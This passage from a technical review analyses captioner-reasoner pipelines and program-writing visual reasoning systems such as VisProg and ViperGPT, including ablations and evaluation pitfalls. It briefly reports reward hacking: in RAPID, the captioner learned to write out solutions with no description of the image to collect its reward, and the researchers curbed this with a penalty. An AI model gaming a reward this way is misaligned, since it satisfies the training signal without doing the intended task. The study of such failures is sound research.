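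Captions from Qwen3-VL-4B still contained enough information to answer the question in 67.3% of cases, and captions from GPT-4o-mini did in 60.8%. Roughly a third or more of the questions could therefore no longer be answered, although these are small or older captioners and the strongest models of 2026 might keep more of the information.

Accuracy fell by much less. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 53.9% of the questions correctly from the original images, 48.6% from its own captions and 46.9% from GPT-4o-mini's. This is probably because it already failed on nearly half the questions even with the images, so it could not have used many of the details that the captions dropped. It reached 75.6% with the reference captions, but Kim and colleagues had selected the cases so that those captions were sufficient. Adding Qwen3-VL-4B's own captions to the images did not help, with accuracy at 52.1%.

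### Training the captioner for the reasoner

The captioners in these tests were not trained to describe what a text-only reasoner needs, so defenders of the approach can argue that better captioners, or ones trained for this purpose, would lose less information.

There is some evidence for the first part in Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*. They had four sizes of the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, caption the images in ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 questions, some 80% of them mathematical. A text-only reasoner with 8 billion parameters then answered from the captions:

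| Size of captioner | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner's accuracy | 66.1% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

With captions from the 32B and 72B models, the reasoner passed 75%. These captions were question-aware, since the prompt included the question and asked for the relevant details without an answer. The comparison lacks a no-image baseline, and mathematical questions often state much of the problem in words, so the full 75% can't be attributed to the captions. The 9-point rise from the smallest captioner to the largest did come from the captions, because nothing else changed, but larger captioners might have worked out some of the solution despite the instruction. The near-identical scores at 32B and 72B suggest that something other than the captioner had become the limit, perhaps the reasoner. Tu and colleagues went on to use captions as an extra signal when training a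 VLM, and the finished model still answers from the image.

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, trained the captioner directly on whether its captions led to correct answers. Their system is called RAPID. For each image and question, the captioner writes four captions. A text-only reasoner answers from each one, and a caption earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares the captions with one another through the advantage

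$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of caption $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and the update makes the first and last captions more likely. Only the captioner changes. If all four captions succeed or all four fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

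The captioner soon began to solve the problem and write down the solution, which earned the reward without any description of the image. Gou and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.1 from the reward when the answer was right but the output contained no caption. The penalty matters most when all four outputs lead to the right answer, because the one without a caption then has the lowest reward and training discourages it. With the penalty, more than 95% of the outputs contained a real caption during the first 150 training steps, whereas the share fell quickly without it.

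They tested the system on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. At this stage the reasoner, Qwen3-8B, received both a caption and a tentative solution from the VLM. The table adds one component at a time:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, end to end | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-8B answering from its caption and tentative solution | 47.5% |
| With training to improve the tentative solutions | 50.5% |
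| With caption training, no penalty | 52.2% |
| With caption training and the penalty | 53.2% |

Caption training accounts for 2.7 of the 11.2 points gained. Handing the problem to a stronger reasoner contributed twice as much, and the reasoner receives a tentative solution as well as a caption. So RAPID shows that rewards can improve captions, but it is weaker evidence that captions alone can replace the image. The improvement carried over to reasoners that were not used in training, so developers can replace the reasoner without retraining the captioner.

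The choice of reasoner during training affected what the captioner learned. Final accuracy was 53.2% with a reasoner of intermediate ability, 51.9% with a weaker one and 51.3% with a stronger one. Gou and colleagues suggest that the strong reasoner could answer correctly from brief captions, so training rewarded the captioner for leaving details out, and that training with the weak one led to overlong captions that contained faulty solutions.

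In RAPID, the captioner was easier to train when it saw the question. Without the question, its rewards fluctuated without rising steadily. Before this training, question-agnostic captions had worked slightly better, perhaps because the VLM had already been trained more on writing them. After it, question-aware captions scored 53.2% and question-agnostic captions 51.1%.

Question-agnostic captions can still improve if the reward covers more than one question per image. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) generates several multiple-choice questions for each of about 75,000 images and keeps only those that a small VLM answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. The captioner never sees these questions. A text-only reasoner answers a sample of them using only the caption, with the options shuffled, and its average accuracy is the captioner's reward. Averaging probably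 makes the reward steadier than a single right or wrong answer would, and it favors captions that cover more of the image.

In the *Prism* set-up, the resulting 3B captioner beat its untrained version by 8.4 points on average and came close to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times its size. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), reports that such training raised a 3B captioner's scores by 24.6 points on InfoVQA, which uses infographics, and 14.9 on ChartQA, but by 8.6 on MMStar and 6.5 on the general benchmark SEED. This agrees with CaptionQA's finding that fuller captions help most with text-heavy images, since charts and infographics consist largely of words and numbers that a caption can copy.

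A reward based on answers checks only the parts of a caption that the questions cover. If the captioner mentions an object that isn't in the image, the reward doesn't change unless a question is about that object. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning, and it adds a separate reward for correctness. Even an accurate caption will sometimes omit a detail needed to answer a later question. The reasoner then has to guess, abstain or get more information from the image, for example by asking the perceiver another question, as in *Be My Eyes* (2025).

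## VisProg and ViperGPT, 2022 to 2023: programs that call detectors

A system can avoid the gaps in a caption by calling perception modules for each question. NS-VQA's programs had run only on a finished table, and its parser needed training. By 2022, large language models could write short programs from a few examples in the prompt. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, used GPT-3 this way in a system called VisProg. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, in a similar way. Both systems combine existing modules without any training.

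### VisProg: example programs and an interpreter

VisProg's prompt is laid out like PICa's, except that each worked example pairs a question with a hand-written program, and GPT-3 writes a program for the new question instead of an answer. Each line names a module, its inputs and a variable for the output. For "What colour is the cushion to the left of the lamp?", a program in VisProg's notation would look like this:

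```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='lamp')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What colour is the cushion?')
RESULT=ANSWER0
```

`Loc` calls OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, and `Vqa` calls ViLT, a small VLM. An interpreter runs the program one line at a time and keeps a dictionary of variables, which at first holds only the image. For each line, it looks up the inputs, runs the module and stores the output under the new name. After two lines, the dictionary also holds the lamp's box and the part of the photograph to the left of it. ViLT then gets an easy question about a crop instead of the full question about the whole image.

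VisProg does calculations with a module called `Eval`, which evaluates a Python expression, for example to turn a count into "yes" or "no". Some of its 20 modules edit images or look up facts. To use VisProg on GQA, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 training questions and put up to 24 of them in a prompt.

### ViperGPT: an API and ordinary Python

ViperGPT's prompt consists mainly of an API specification, which lists each function with its input and output types, a description and short examples of use. Leaving out the functions' code saves space and lets developers replace a detector without rewriting the prompt. Codex then writes a Python function, and the standard Python interpreter runs it, so programs can use loops, conditions, sorting and arithmetic.

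| Functions | Model behind them | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| `find`, `exists` | GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector | Crops of the objects that match a noun phrase, or whether there are any |
| `verify_property`, `best_text_match`, `best_image_match` | X-VLM, an image-text matcher | Whether an object has a property, or which phrase or crop fits best |
| `compute_depth` | MiDaS, a depth estimator | The median depth of a crop |
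| `simple_query` | BLIP-2, a VLM | A short answer to a question about a crop |
| `llm_query`, `select_answer` | GPT-3 | An answer to a text question, or a choice among options |

Taking the median gives a program one depth per crop, which it can compare with another.

Surís and colleagues gave ViperGPT different functions for different benchmarks. The OK-VQA version has only `simple_query` and `llm_query`, so its programs never call a detector. In one OK-VQA example, the image shows a toy and the question is what the live version of it does in the winter. The program queries BLIP-2 to identify the toy, gets "bear", and then sends GPT-3 the question of what bears do in the winter. An end-to-end model answered "ski" to the same OK-VQA question.

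The specification's examples handle relations in different ways. One sends "What is in front of the horse?" straight to BLIP-2 because the question contains a relation. Another looks for a black cup on top of a table by checking whether the cup's centre is higher than the table's. That rule would fix the earlier program for the black cats on the sofa. If the sofa's box runs from 180 to 480 pixels below the top of the photograph, its centre is at 330. The two black cats on the sofa have centres above that, at 265 and 260, and the cat on the rug has its centre below it, at 465, so the program would correctly return 2. However, it would also wrongly count a black cat on a windowsill behind the sofa.

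### Writing the program without the image

Surís and colleagues describe the two stages as

$$z = \pi(q), \qquad r = \phi(x, z),$$

where $q$ is the question, $x$ the image, $z$ the program and $r$ the result. In both ViperGPT and VisProg, the language model $\pi$ receives the question but not the image.

A program can include branches for what the modules might return. One ViperGPT program checks whether there is a backpack to the right of the man, and passes the whole question to BLIP-2 if the detector finds no man. But the language model can write such a branch only for a problem that the question suggests. For a request to find the car in the correct lane, Surís and colleagues had to add the picture's location in a comment. Codex then wrote opposite comparisons for the United States and the United Kingdom. A road sign might have revealed the country, but Codex had no access to the picture.

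### Eight muffins and two children

ViperGPT's opening example is a photograph of two children and eight muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. In shortened form, the program is:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
return str(len(muffins) // len(kids))
```

GLIP finds eight muffins and two children, and the program divides the counts with Python's `//` operator, which rounds down, and returns 4. Surís and colleagues use this example to argue for programs, because Python divides correctly whatever the numbers are, while a neural network may fail on numbers unlike those in its training data.

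Python's division is only as good as the counts it receives, though. Here is what the same program returns if the detector makes mistakes:

| What the detector finds | Muffins | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, correctly | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| One muffin too few | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| One muffin too many | 9 | 2 | 4, right by luck |
| A third child, on a poster | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| No children | 8 | 0 | Crash (division by zero) |

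The extra muffin doesn't change the answer because the program rounds down. If there were really nine muffins, missing one would still give the right answer, but adding one would give 5, which is wrong. A detector that returns the child on the poster for "kid" is arguably correct, and the program would have needed another step to check who can eat a muffin. Surís and colleagues removed error handling from the programs they printed, so the version they ran may have had a check to prevent the crash.

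Small error rates also add up. Suppose the detector finds each of the ten objects independently with probability 0.95 and never reports anything extra. The probability that it finds all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so the program fails about four times in ten. To succeed nine times in ten, the detector would need to find each object about 99% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because bad lighting or a crowded table tends to hide several objects at once. That makes the chance of finding everything higher than 60% for the same average rate, with more misses in the photographs where something goes wrong.

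The effect of a detection error also depends on the question. The program would still answer "Are there more muffins than children?" correctly if the detector missed five muffins. Questions about fair shares, exact counts or "the second from the left" leave much less room for error.

### The results at the time

On a sample of GQA questions, ViLT alone scored 47.8% and VisProg scored 50.5%. Gupta and Kembhavi got the VisProg score by running it five times with different example programs and taking the most common answer. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, barely above ViLT. With 20 selected examples, four of them written to cover failures on other questions, a single run scored 50.0%.

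NLVR tests whether a system can tell if a statement about a pair of photographs is true. The question-answering version of ViLT takes one image at a time, so VisProg's program uses it to answer questions about each photograph separately, then combines the answers with a logical expression. VisProg scored 62.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing and 76.3% for a version of ViLT trained on NLVR.

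ViperGPT's gains over its own modules were larger. In RefCOCO, one of its benchmarks, a system must predict the box around the object that a phrase describes. The score is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. RefCOCO+ is a version without location words such as "left".

| Benchmark | Module alone | ViperGPT | Best listed system trained for the task |
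|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 55.0 (GLIP) | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| RefCOCO+ | 52.2 (GLIP) | 67.0 | 91.7 |
| GQA | 44.7 (BLIP-2) | 48.1 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA | 45.9 (BLIP-2) | 51.9 | 58.8 |

ViperGPT's biggest gain was on RefCOCO, where a program can resolve a phrase like "the second person from the left" by running a detector and sorting the results. On GQA, it gained only 3.4 points and remained far behind trained systems.

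ViperGPT's RefCOCO result was hard to reproduce. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, ran the official code and got 60.5 instead of 72.0. OpenAI had withdrawn Codex by then, so the researchers used GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the difference. The prompt also contained 16 example programs written for this dataset, with advice such as returning the whole person when the phrase describes clothing. Without these examples, the score fell to 46.7, below the score of GLIP alone.

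Stanic and colleagues also found two fallbacks in ViperGPT's code. If a program failed to return a box, the system returned an average box, and if a program crashed on GQA, BLIP-2 answered the question. ViperGPT's scores therefore measure the combined effect of the programs, the hand-written examples and these fallbacks. Khandelwal and colleagues ran an ablation to examine how much the programs contributed.

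*Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third system, CodeVQA, in which Codex writes Python that calls no object detector. The main function captions the parts of the image most relevant to a question and passes the captions to a language model. The baseline runs this same function once, on the original question, which makes the effect of the programs easier to isolate than in the other two systems. Programs raised accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0% on GQA, and from 45.8% to 50.7% on COVR, whose questions concern sets of up to five images. The gain was roughly 30 points on GQA questions about left and right or top and bottom, where a program can compare coordinates.

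### Bad programs or bad modules

As with NS-VQA, researchers can trace an error through the recorded steps. Gupta and Kembhavi did this by hand for about 100 cases per task. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading cause of error and affected 16% of the cases. If about half the answers were wrong, as in the main results, wrong programs caused roughly a third of the errors. On NLVR, the main source of error was ViLT, the VQA module, and they estimated that a better one could improve performance by up to 24%.

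Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, attributed more of the errors to the programs. They examined 100 examples each from GQA, NLVR and RefCOCOg, a version of RefCOCO with longer descriptions. Errors in program logic accounted for 58% of all errors, and 49% to 62% on the individual datasets. In the audit of CodeVQA, by contrast, only 14% of 100 wrong answers on COVR involved a faulty program, while 31% involved irrelevant captions and 25% involved a mistake by the language model that answered from the captions.

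These figures depend on both the model that writes the programs and the modules the programs call. CodeVQA used Codex, with example programs chosen for their similarity to each question, and its captions were a weak source of visual detail. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with open code models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. With a stronger program-writing model, a larger share of the errors would come from the modules, even if the modules stayed the same.

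Many of the program errors are basic. For "the second person from the right", Stanic and colleagues found a program that correctly sorted the people from left to right but then took the second person in the list instead of the second to last. Programs for videos similarly confused earlier and later.

### Attempts at repair

Stanic and colleagues responded by adding functions for spatial tasks, such as sorting objects from left to right or finding the object closest to a given one. They also replaced the hand-written examples in the prompt with programs the system wrote itself, without changing the model's weights. The system attempts 16 questions with known answers, and the programs that answer correctly become the examples. If a program crashes, the language model writes a new one. If the detector finds nothing, the system lowers the confidence threshold and tries again.

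They tested these changes with a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the program writer and newer vision modules. Each row adds one change to those above it:

| System | RefCOCO | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT's functions | 38.4 | 27.9 |
| With spatial functions | 42.3 | 30.0 |
| With its own successful programs as examples | 47.3 | 30.6 |
| With new programs after a crash | 48.2 | 32.4 |
| With a lower threshold after a failed detection | 51.2 | 33.4 |

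On RefCOCO, the programs did much better than the detector alone, which scored 33.5. On GQA, however, breaking the questions into steps made the answers worse, even with every repair. PaLI-3, the VLM that the programs used for simple questions, scored 40.1 when it answered the original questions directly, higher than the programs' score.

*PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) borrows the programming practice of writing tests before code. A language model first writes tests that any reasonable answer should pass. For "What kind of cuisine is this?", they check that the answer is text, has one or two words, and names a type of cuisine, with a language model used to confirm the last. The prompt for generating the main program includes these tests, which are then run on the program's output. If the output fails a test or the program crashes, BLIP-2 answers the question instead.

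With the open model Llama 3 8B as the program writer, PropTest raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA from 40.1% to 46.1%. Without PropTest, ViperGPT had scored below BLIP-2 alone (42.4%), the model its programs use as a fallback. When the tests appeared in the prompt but did not run, accuracy was still 45.8%, so running them added only 0.3 points. Most of the gain apparently came from describing the answer beforehand, which led to better programs.

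This is consistent with the tests being weak. Koo and colleagues found that many wrong answers passed because a test for a yes-or-no question often checks only that the answer is "yes" or "no". In the muffin example, a test could check only that the answer is a number, so the wrong answer 3 would pass.

VDebugger uses two trained language models to find and fix errors in the program. A critic decides whether the program is correct and marks any faulty part, and a refiner rewrites that part. Both receive the program with a record of its execution, including each line and the values it changed. In one example, the question is whether the skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The record shows two different colours in the list but a final answer of "yes", so the critic marks the last line.

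Training these models takes pairs of correct and faulty programs. Wu and colleagues started from programs that had given the right answer, removed a random part, and had a language model fill it in again. The model usually restored something that worked. To get more errors, they blocked its first choice at some positions. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $i^*$ is the most likely token, the model samples from

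$$p_i^{\text{tail}} = \begin{cases} 0 & i = i^* \\ \dfrac{p_i}{1 - p_{i^*}} & i \ne i^* \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model gives `>` a probability of 0.80, `<` 0.15 and `>=` 0.05. With `>` blocked, the other two have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the program will probably compare in the wrong direction. The method blocks the most probable token only where its probability is less than 0.9 above the second's, to avoid producing nonsense where only one token fits. On one counting dataset, the method raised the share of attempts that produced a wrong answer from 3.7% to 38.9%. Wu and colleagues collected 47,700 pairs in total.

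With programs from the smaller of the two main program writers, VDebugger raised average accuracy over six datasets from 51.7% to 53.6%. The largest gain was on GQA, from 43.1% to 46.3%. VDebugger also raised accuracy with programs written by GPT-3.5, by up to 4.9 points. Using models not trained for debugging lowered the average, either slightly or by several points depending on the method.

The trained critic correctly classified programs as right or wrong in 74% of cases on average, but the refiner fixed only 10% to 57% of the faulty programs, depending on the dataset. VDebugger also works entirely from text, so if the record shows seven muffins when there were eight, it cannot detect the error.

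### Whether the steps explain the answer

Surís and colleagues describe ViperGPT as faithful by construction, meaning that the program shown is a true account of how the system reached its answer. Earlier module networks lacked this guarantee because their modules did not always do what their names suggested. In ViperGPT, `find` calls a detector trained to find objects, and if the program runs to the end, the answer comes directly from the values in it.

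VisProg saves images of every step, so a user can see when a detector has boxed the wrong object. Gupta and Kembhavi used these records to reword failed instructions, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". On a task of finding and naming people and objects in pictures, this raised the score from 63.7 to 75.7. They measured the gain on the same instructions they had corrected, so it shows what a user can fix by hand rather than how the system would do on new instructions.

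But the program does not show how each module reached its output. If `simple_query` returns "brown" for a black cat, the record contains the wrong answer but no reason for it. A program that passes the whole question to BLIP-2 explains almost nothing. When a program crashes and BLIP-2 takes over, the answer does not come from the program at all.

A program can also be wrong and still give the right answer. When Wu and colleagues collected training data, they treated any program with the right answer as correct. They checked 100 such programs per dataset by hand and found that 16% were wrong on GQA and 40% on NLVR. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that 33% of the programs that gave right answers on their benchmarks were incorrect.

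NLVR does worse because a true-or-false answer is easy to get by chance. Let $w$ be the share of wrong programs, $g$ the chance that a wrong program gives the right answer, and $c$ the chance that a correct program does. Among right answers, the share that comes from wrong programs is

$$\frac{wg}{wg + (1-w)c}.$$

As an invented example, let the share of wrong programs be $w = 0.4$ and the accuracy of correct programs be $c = 0.8$. Wrong programs then produce 29% of the right answers if they are right half the time, and 8% if they are right a tenth of the time. A high score on yes-or-no questions, which a wrong program can often get right by chance, is therefore weak evidence that the programs are sound.

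ViUniT tries to expose such programs by running them on other images. Given only the question, a language model writes several image descriptions with expected answers, and an image generator produces the pictures. The system then runs several candidate programs on these pictures and selects the one with the most correct answers. In one example, the question is whether the picture contains any plastic tables. One candidate answers "yes" if it finds anything plastic or any table, so it is right about any photograph that contains a plastic table. It answered "yes" to all five test pictures and got three right, while a program that checked whether a table was plastic got all five right.

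The tests are unreliable. In the supplement to the conference version, *ViUniT* (2025), annotators judged that 75% of the test pictures matched their expected answers. The most common fault was a missing object. Choosing programs with these tests still raised the share that human graders considered fully correct on GQA from 77% to 86%. The graders had at least three years of Python experience but often disagreed about the exact grade, so readable code evidently does not make every mistake obvious. They agreed more often on whether a program was acceptable at all.

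Panagopoulou and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 11.4 points over a single untested program, across two program writers and three benchmarks, counting every crash as a wrong answer. The supplement also gives scores with an end-to-end model answering after a crash, as ViperGPT's own code does on GQA, and on those the average gain is only about 1.8 points. Most of the measured improvement came from choosing programs that run. The better logic shows up mainly in the human grades, because accuracy gives the same credit to a correct program and a wrong one that happens to produce the right answer.

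Training a program writer by rewarding right answers, as in the later training of NS-VQA's parser, also rewards programs that are right by luck. *ViUniT* compares that reward with one based on the generated tests, which needs no human-written answers. Training the open model CodeLlama-7B on GQA raised its accuracy on a sample of VQAv2 questions from 25.7% to 34.3% with the answer reward and to 35.9% with the test reward. The difference between the two rewards is smaller than the variation between runs. On GQA, however, 9.6% of the model's programs crashed with the test reward, compared with 15.1% with the answer reward. For a second model, CodeGemma-7B, the rates were 2.0% and 9.1%.

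Better programs can even lower the score. In another experiment, the system rewrote programs that had failed too many tests, and a second round of rewriting reduced CodeGemma-7B's accuracy on GQA from 45.8% to 44.4%. According to the supplement, such drops occur because some programs had been right for the wrong reasons and lost their correct answers when the system tried to fix them.

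## Where ViperGPT's advantage came from: the Brown University ablation

ViperGPT's programs can call BLIP-2, a VLM that can answer the whole question by itself, so ViperGPT's score partly reflects BLIP-2's ability. To find out what the other parts add, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University ran an ablation in 2023, removing parts of the system and measuring how the score changed.

Khandelwal and colleagues used five benchmarks. They tested free-form answers on VQAv2, GQA, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, and multiple choice on A-OKVQA and the school science questions in ScienceQA that come with an image. They kept the same models inside ViperGPT, with Codex writing the programs, but changed the prompt. Surís and colleagues had picked a different set of functions for each benchmark, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues gave Codex the full image API every time. This made the comparison with BLIP-2 more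 even, since BLIP-2 gets the same short prompt on every benchmark.

### The gain disappears with a general prompt

The main result covers GQA and OK-VQA, the two question-answering benchmarks on photographs for which Surís and colleagues had published scores. These are string-matching scores, with the difference from BLIP-2 in brackets:

| System | GQA | OK-VQA | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
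| BLIP-2 alone, rerun | 41.9 | 40.8 | |
| ViperGPT as published | 48.1 (+6.2) | 51.9 (+11.1) | +8.7 |
| ViperGPT with the full API | 44.0 (+2.1) | 37.2 (−3.6) | −0.8 |

The size of ViperGPT's original gain depends on the baseline. BLIP-2's published scores, 44.7 and 45.9, were higher than its scores in the rerun, and ViperGPT's average gain over the published scores was only 4.7 points. The rerun is arguably the better baseline because it runs BLIP-2 with the same settings as inside ViperGPT. With either baseline, the version with the full API has no average gain.

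Scoring with a language-model judge gives similar results. ViperGPT with the full API beat BLIP-2 by 1.5 points on GQA and trailed it by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the other three free-form benchmarks. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The VQAv2 test used 1,000 questions, so a score near 64% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the published gain came from choosing modules for each task. That is plausible for OK-VQA, where the original version's short list of functions did not include a detector that Codex could call unnecessarily. But the original prompts also contained example programs for each benchmark, and the Brown researchers did not have the full set of those prompts. One published example for OK-VQA answers the question "Who is famous for allegedly doing this in a lightning storm?" in two ways. It asks BLIP-2 what is being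 done and passes the result to GPT-3, then asks BLIP-2 the original question directly. Another function produces a final answer from the two guesses. ViperGPT with the full API lost both this procedure and the short list of functions.

The study therefore can't separate the effect of the modules from the effect of the examples. The examples may well have mattered more, because removing them lowered ViperGPT's RefCOCO score by about 14 points when Stanic and colleagues reran the official code. Either way, the advantage over BLIP-2 seems to have depended on fitting ViperGPT to each benchmark.

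### Removing BLIP-2, or everything else

Two further versions kept the program writer. One removed BLIP-2, and the other kept BLIP-2 as the only module. The free-form scores below come from the judge. The last row gives the better score from two prompts on each benchmark, one of which included three examples from that benchmark's training set.

| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
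|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT with the full API | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| Without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| With only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 84% of its performance on free-form answers and 87% on multiple choice. With only BLIP-2, it kept 95% and 122%.

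The 84% and 95% add up to more than 100% because the modules can partly replace one another, so these percentages are not shares of the credit. Without BLIP-2, for example, a program can still find a cap with the detector and use the image-text matcher to decide whether the cap is "gold" or "white". Khandelwal and colleagues interpret the 84% as a sign that many modules make the system robust.

The 95% is little evidence of how much the programs help, because many programs in that version passed the question to BLIP-2 in one step. BLIP-2 without any program did slightly better than the full system on average. GQA is the exception. The other modules do seem to help there, since programs scored 52.6 with all the modules and 47.8 with only BLIP-2.

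### How the metric changes the result

String matching makes the loss of BLIP-2 look much worse:

| Benchmark | Metric | Full API | Without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | String matching | 37.2 | 7.7 |
| OK-VQA | Judge | 57.1 | 49.6 |
| A-OKVQA | String matching | 39.5 | 4.9 |
| A-OKVQA | Judge | 61.7 | 44.9 |

On OK-VQA, the system lost 79% of its score when answers were graded by string matching and 13% under the other metric. Across all four free-form benchmarks, it kept less than half of its performance by string matching and 84% by the other metric.

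The score of 7.7 probably understates the system's knowledge. The small question-only network from 2019 scored 14.93% on OK-VQA without any image. On A-OKVQA, Schwenk and colleagues got 13.0% from a GPT-3 model that read only the question, while a system with a detector and an image-text matcher got 4.9% in the Brown ablation. The likely reason is that the system's answers were worded differently from the dataset's. The 2019 network was trained on the dataset's short answers, and GPT-3 had ten example answers in its prompt. Without BLIP-2, more of ViperGPT's answers presumably came from InstructGPT, which tends to write phrases and sentences that don't match any of the dataset's answers.

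The 49.6 score has the opposite problem, because correct guesses count toward it. One OK-VQA question asks what the live version of a toy does in the winter, and a model could guess "hibernate" without seeing the toy. The version without BLIP-2 could still use InstructGPT to make such guesses. The study has no baseline without images, so we can't tell how many of the 49.6 points depended on the image.

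Such a baseline could change the result a lot. If $F$ is the full system's score, $A$ the score after removing a module, and $B$ the no-image baseline, the share of the image-dependent score that survives is roughly

$$\frac{A - B}{F - B}.$$

Subtracting an invented baseline of 40 from both OK-VQA figures gives a share of $(49.6 - 40)/(57.1 - 40) \approx 56\%$. Without the subtraction, the share is 87%.

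The evidence for the judge is also incomplete. Khandelwal and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 50 questions each from VQAv2, GQA and A-OKVQA, but they did not include OK-VQA or any answers from the version without BLIP-2, which is where the two metrics disagree most.

Random guessing scores 26.7% on the multiple-choice A-OKVQA validation questions, so BLIP-2's 26.2% is no better than chance, even though the judge accepted 63.5% of its free-form answers to the same questions. ViperGPT's lead of almost 27 points probably comes from how each system picked an option. BLIP-2 chose the option it rated most probable, while InstructGPT matched ViperGPT's free-form answer to the most similar option. The lead is therefore weak evidence that generating programs helps. Schwenk and colleagues found that CLIP, an image-text matcher, scored 56.3%, higher than ViperGPT's 52.9%, by picking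 the option that best fitted the image without reading the question.

On ScienceQA, even the full system scored at about chance. *Learn to Explain* (2022), which introduced the benchmark, reports 40.1% accuracy for random choice on the test questions with images. On the validation questions, BLIP-2 scored 37.0% and ViperGPT 36.0%. The 122% is therefore hard to interpret, because it is partly a ratio to a score that guessing would match.

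### Breaking questions down in code or in plain language

Programs are one way to break a question into steps. The Brown study compared them with the conversation between InstructGPT and BLIP-2 described earlier, which it calls Successive Prompting. For the comparison, the programs could also call only BLIP-2. The free-form scores again come from the judge:

| Benchmark | Programs | Plain language |
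|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| GQA | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| OK-VQA | 53.8 | 45.1 |
| A-OKVQA | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 47.7 | 64.6 |

The plain-language method reached 92% of the programs' performance on free-form answers and did better on multiple choice. It had no loops, lists or arithmetic, so the programs' formal structure was evidently not essential for these questions. Khandelwal and colleagues found no clear pattern in which types of question suited each method.

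One of their examples shows why reading the answers can help. The question is which part of an animal would be used in a game played with the items a man is holding. The program asks BLIP-2 what the animal is, gets "dog", then asks the original question with "dog" filled in and gets "tail". In the conversation, BLIP-2 first describes a man carrying a dog. InstructGPT then asks what the man is doing with the dog, BLIP-2 replies that they are playing frisbee, and InstructGPT answers "the dog's mouth". The program could also have asked about the game, but Codex wrote every step before BLIP-2 had given any answers.

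The comparison also changes which model produces the final answer. In the conversation, InstructGPT does and can use its own knowledge, whereas in the programs the answer usually comes from BLIP-2 and InstructGPT only matches it to an option. That may explain most of the 17-point difference on ScienceQA, where knowledge of science matters. *Learn to Explain* reports that the same version of InstructGPT, given a caption and any text that came with the question, scored 65.7% on test questions with images. It did about as well as Successive Prompting without asking any follow-up questions. A fairer test would give InstructGPT the program's results and have it write the final answer in both methods.

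### Crashes on less familiar benchmarks

Modular systems are supposed to adapt easily to new tasks, so Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how often ViperGPT's programs failed to run. On VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, which they treat as familiar tasks for ViperGPT, 1% to 2% of the programs failed. The rate was 4% on A-OKVQA with free-form answers, 14% on A-OKVQA with multiple choice, and 21% on ScienceQA.

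A-OKVQA uses the same questions in its free-form and multiple-choice versions, but adding the options more than tripled the failures, so an unfamiliar subject can't be the only cause. Undefined names caused 61% of runtime errors in the multiple-choice version, compared with 13% in the free-form version. Better instructions about the options might have prevented many of these crashes.

Some A-OKVQA questions would be difficult for any program written without seeing the image. One asks, "Which position will the red jacket most likely finish in?" The photograph shows a ski race, so the program has to find the racers, work out which way they are heading and sort them in that direction. The question doesn't mention skiing or a race course.

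In the version with only BLIP-2, adding three examples from each benchmark raised scores by about 2 points on the familiar benchmarks but lowered A-OKVQA's free-form score from 57.8 to 47.2. The examples were randomly drawn only once, so a different three might have lowered that score less.

### Tasks and models outside the study

The ablation did not include RefCOCO, on which ViperGPT had its largest published gain. BLIP-2 can't explain that gain, because the RefCOCO version did not use it. Surís and colleagues ran their own test on RefCOCO, replacing one component at a time with a default that carried no information, such as having `find` return the whole image. Perception modules and Python operations were about equally important. But Stanic and colleagues got lower scores in their rerun, which makes the size of the gain doubtful.

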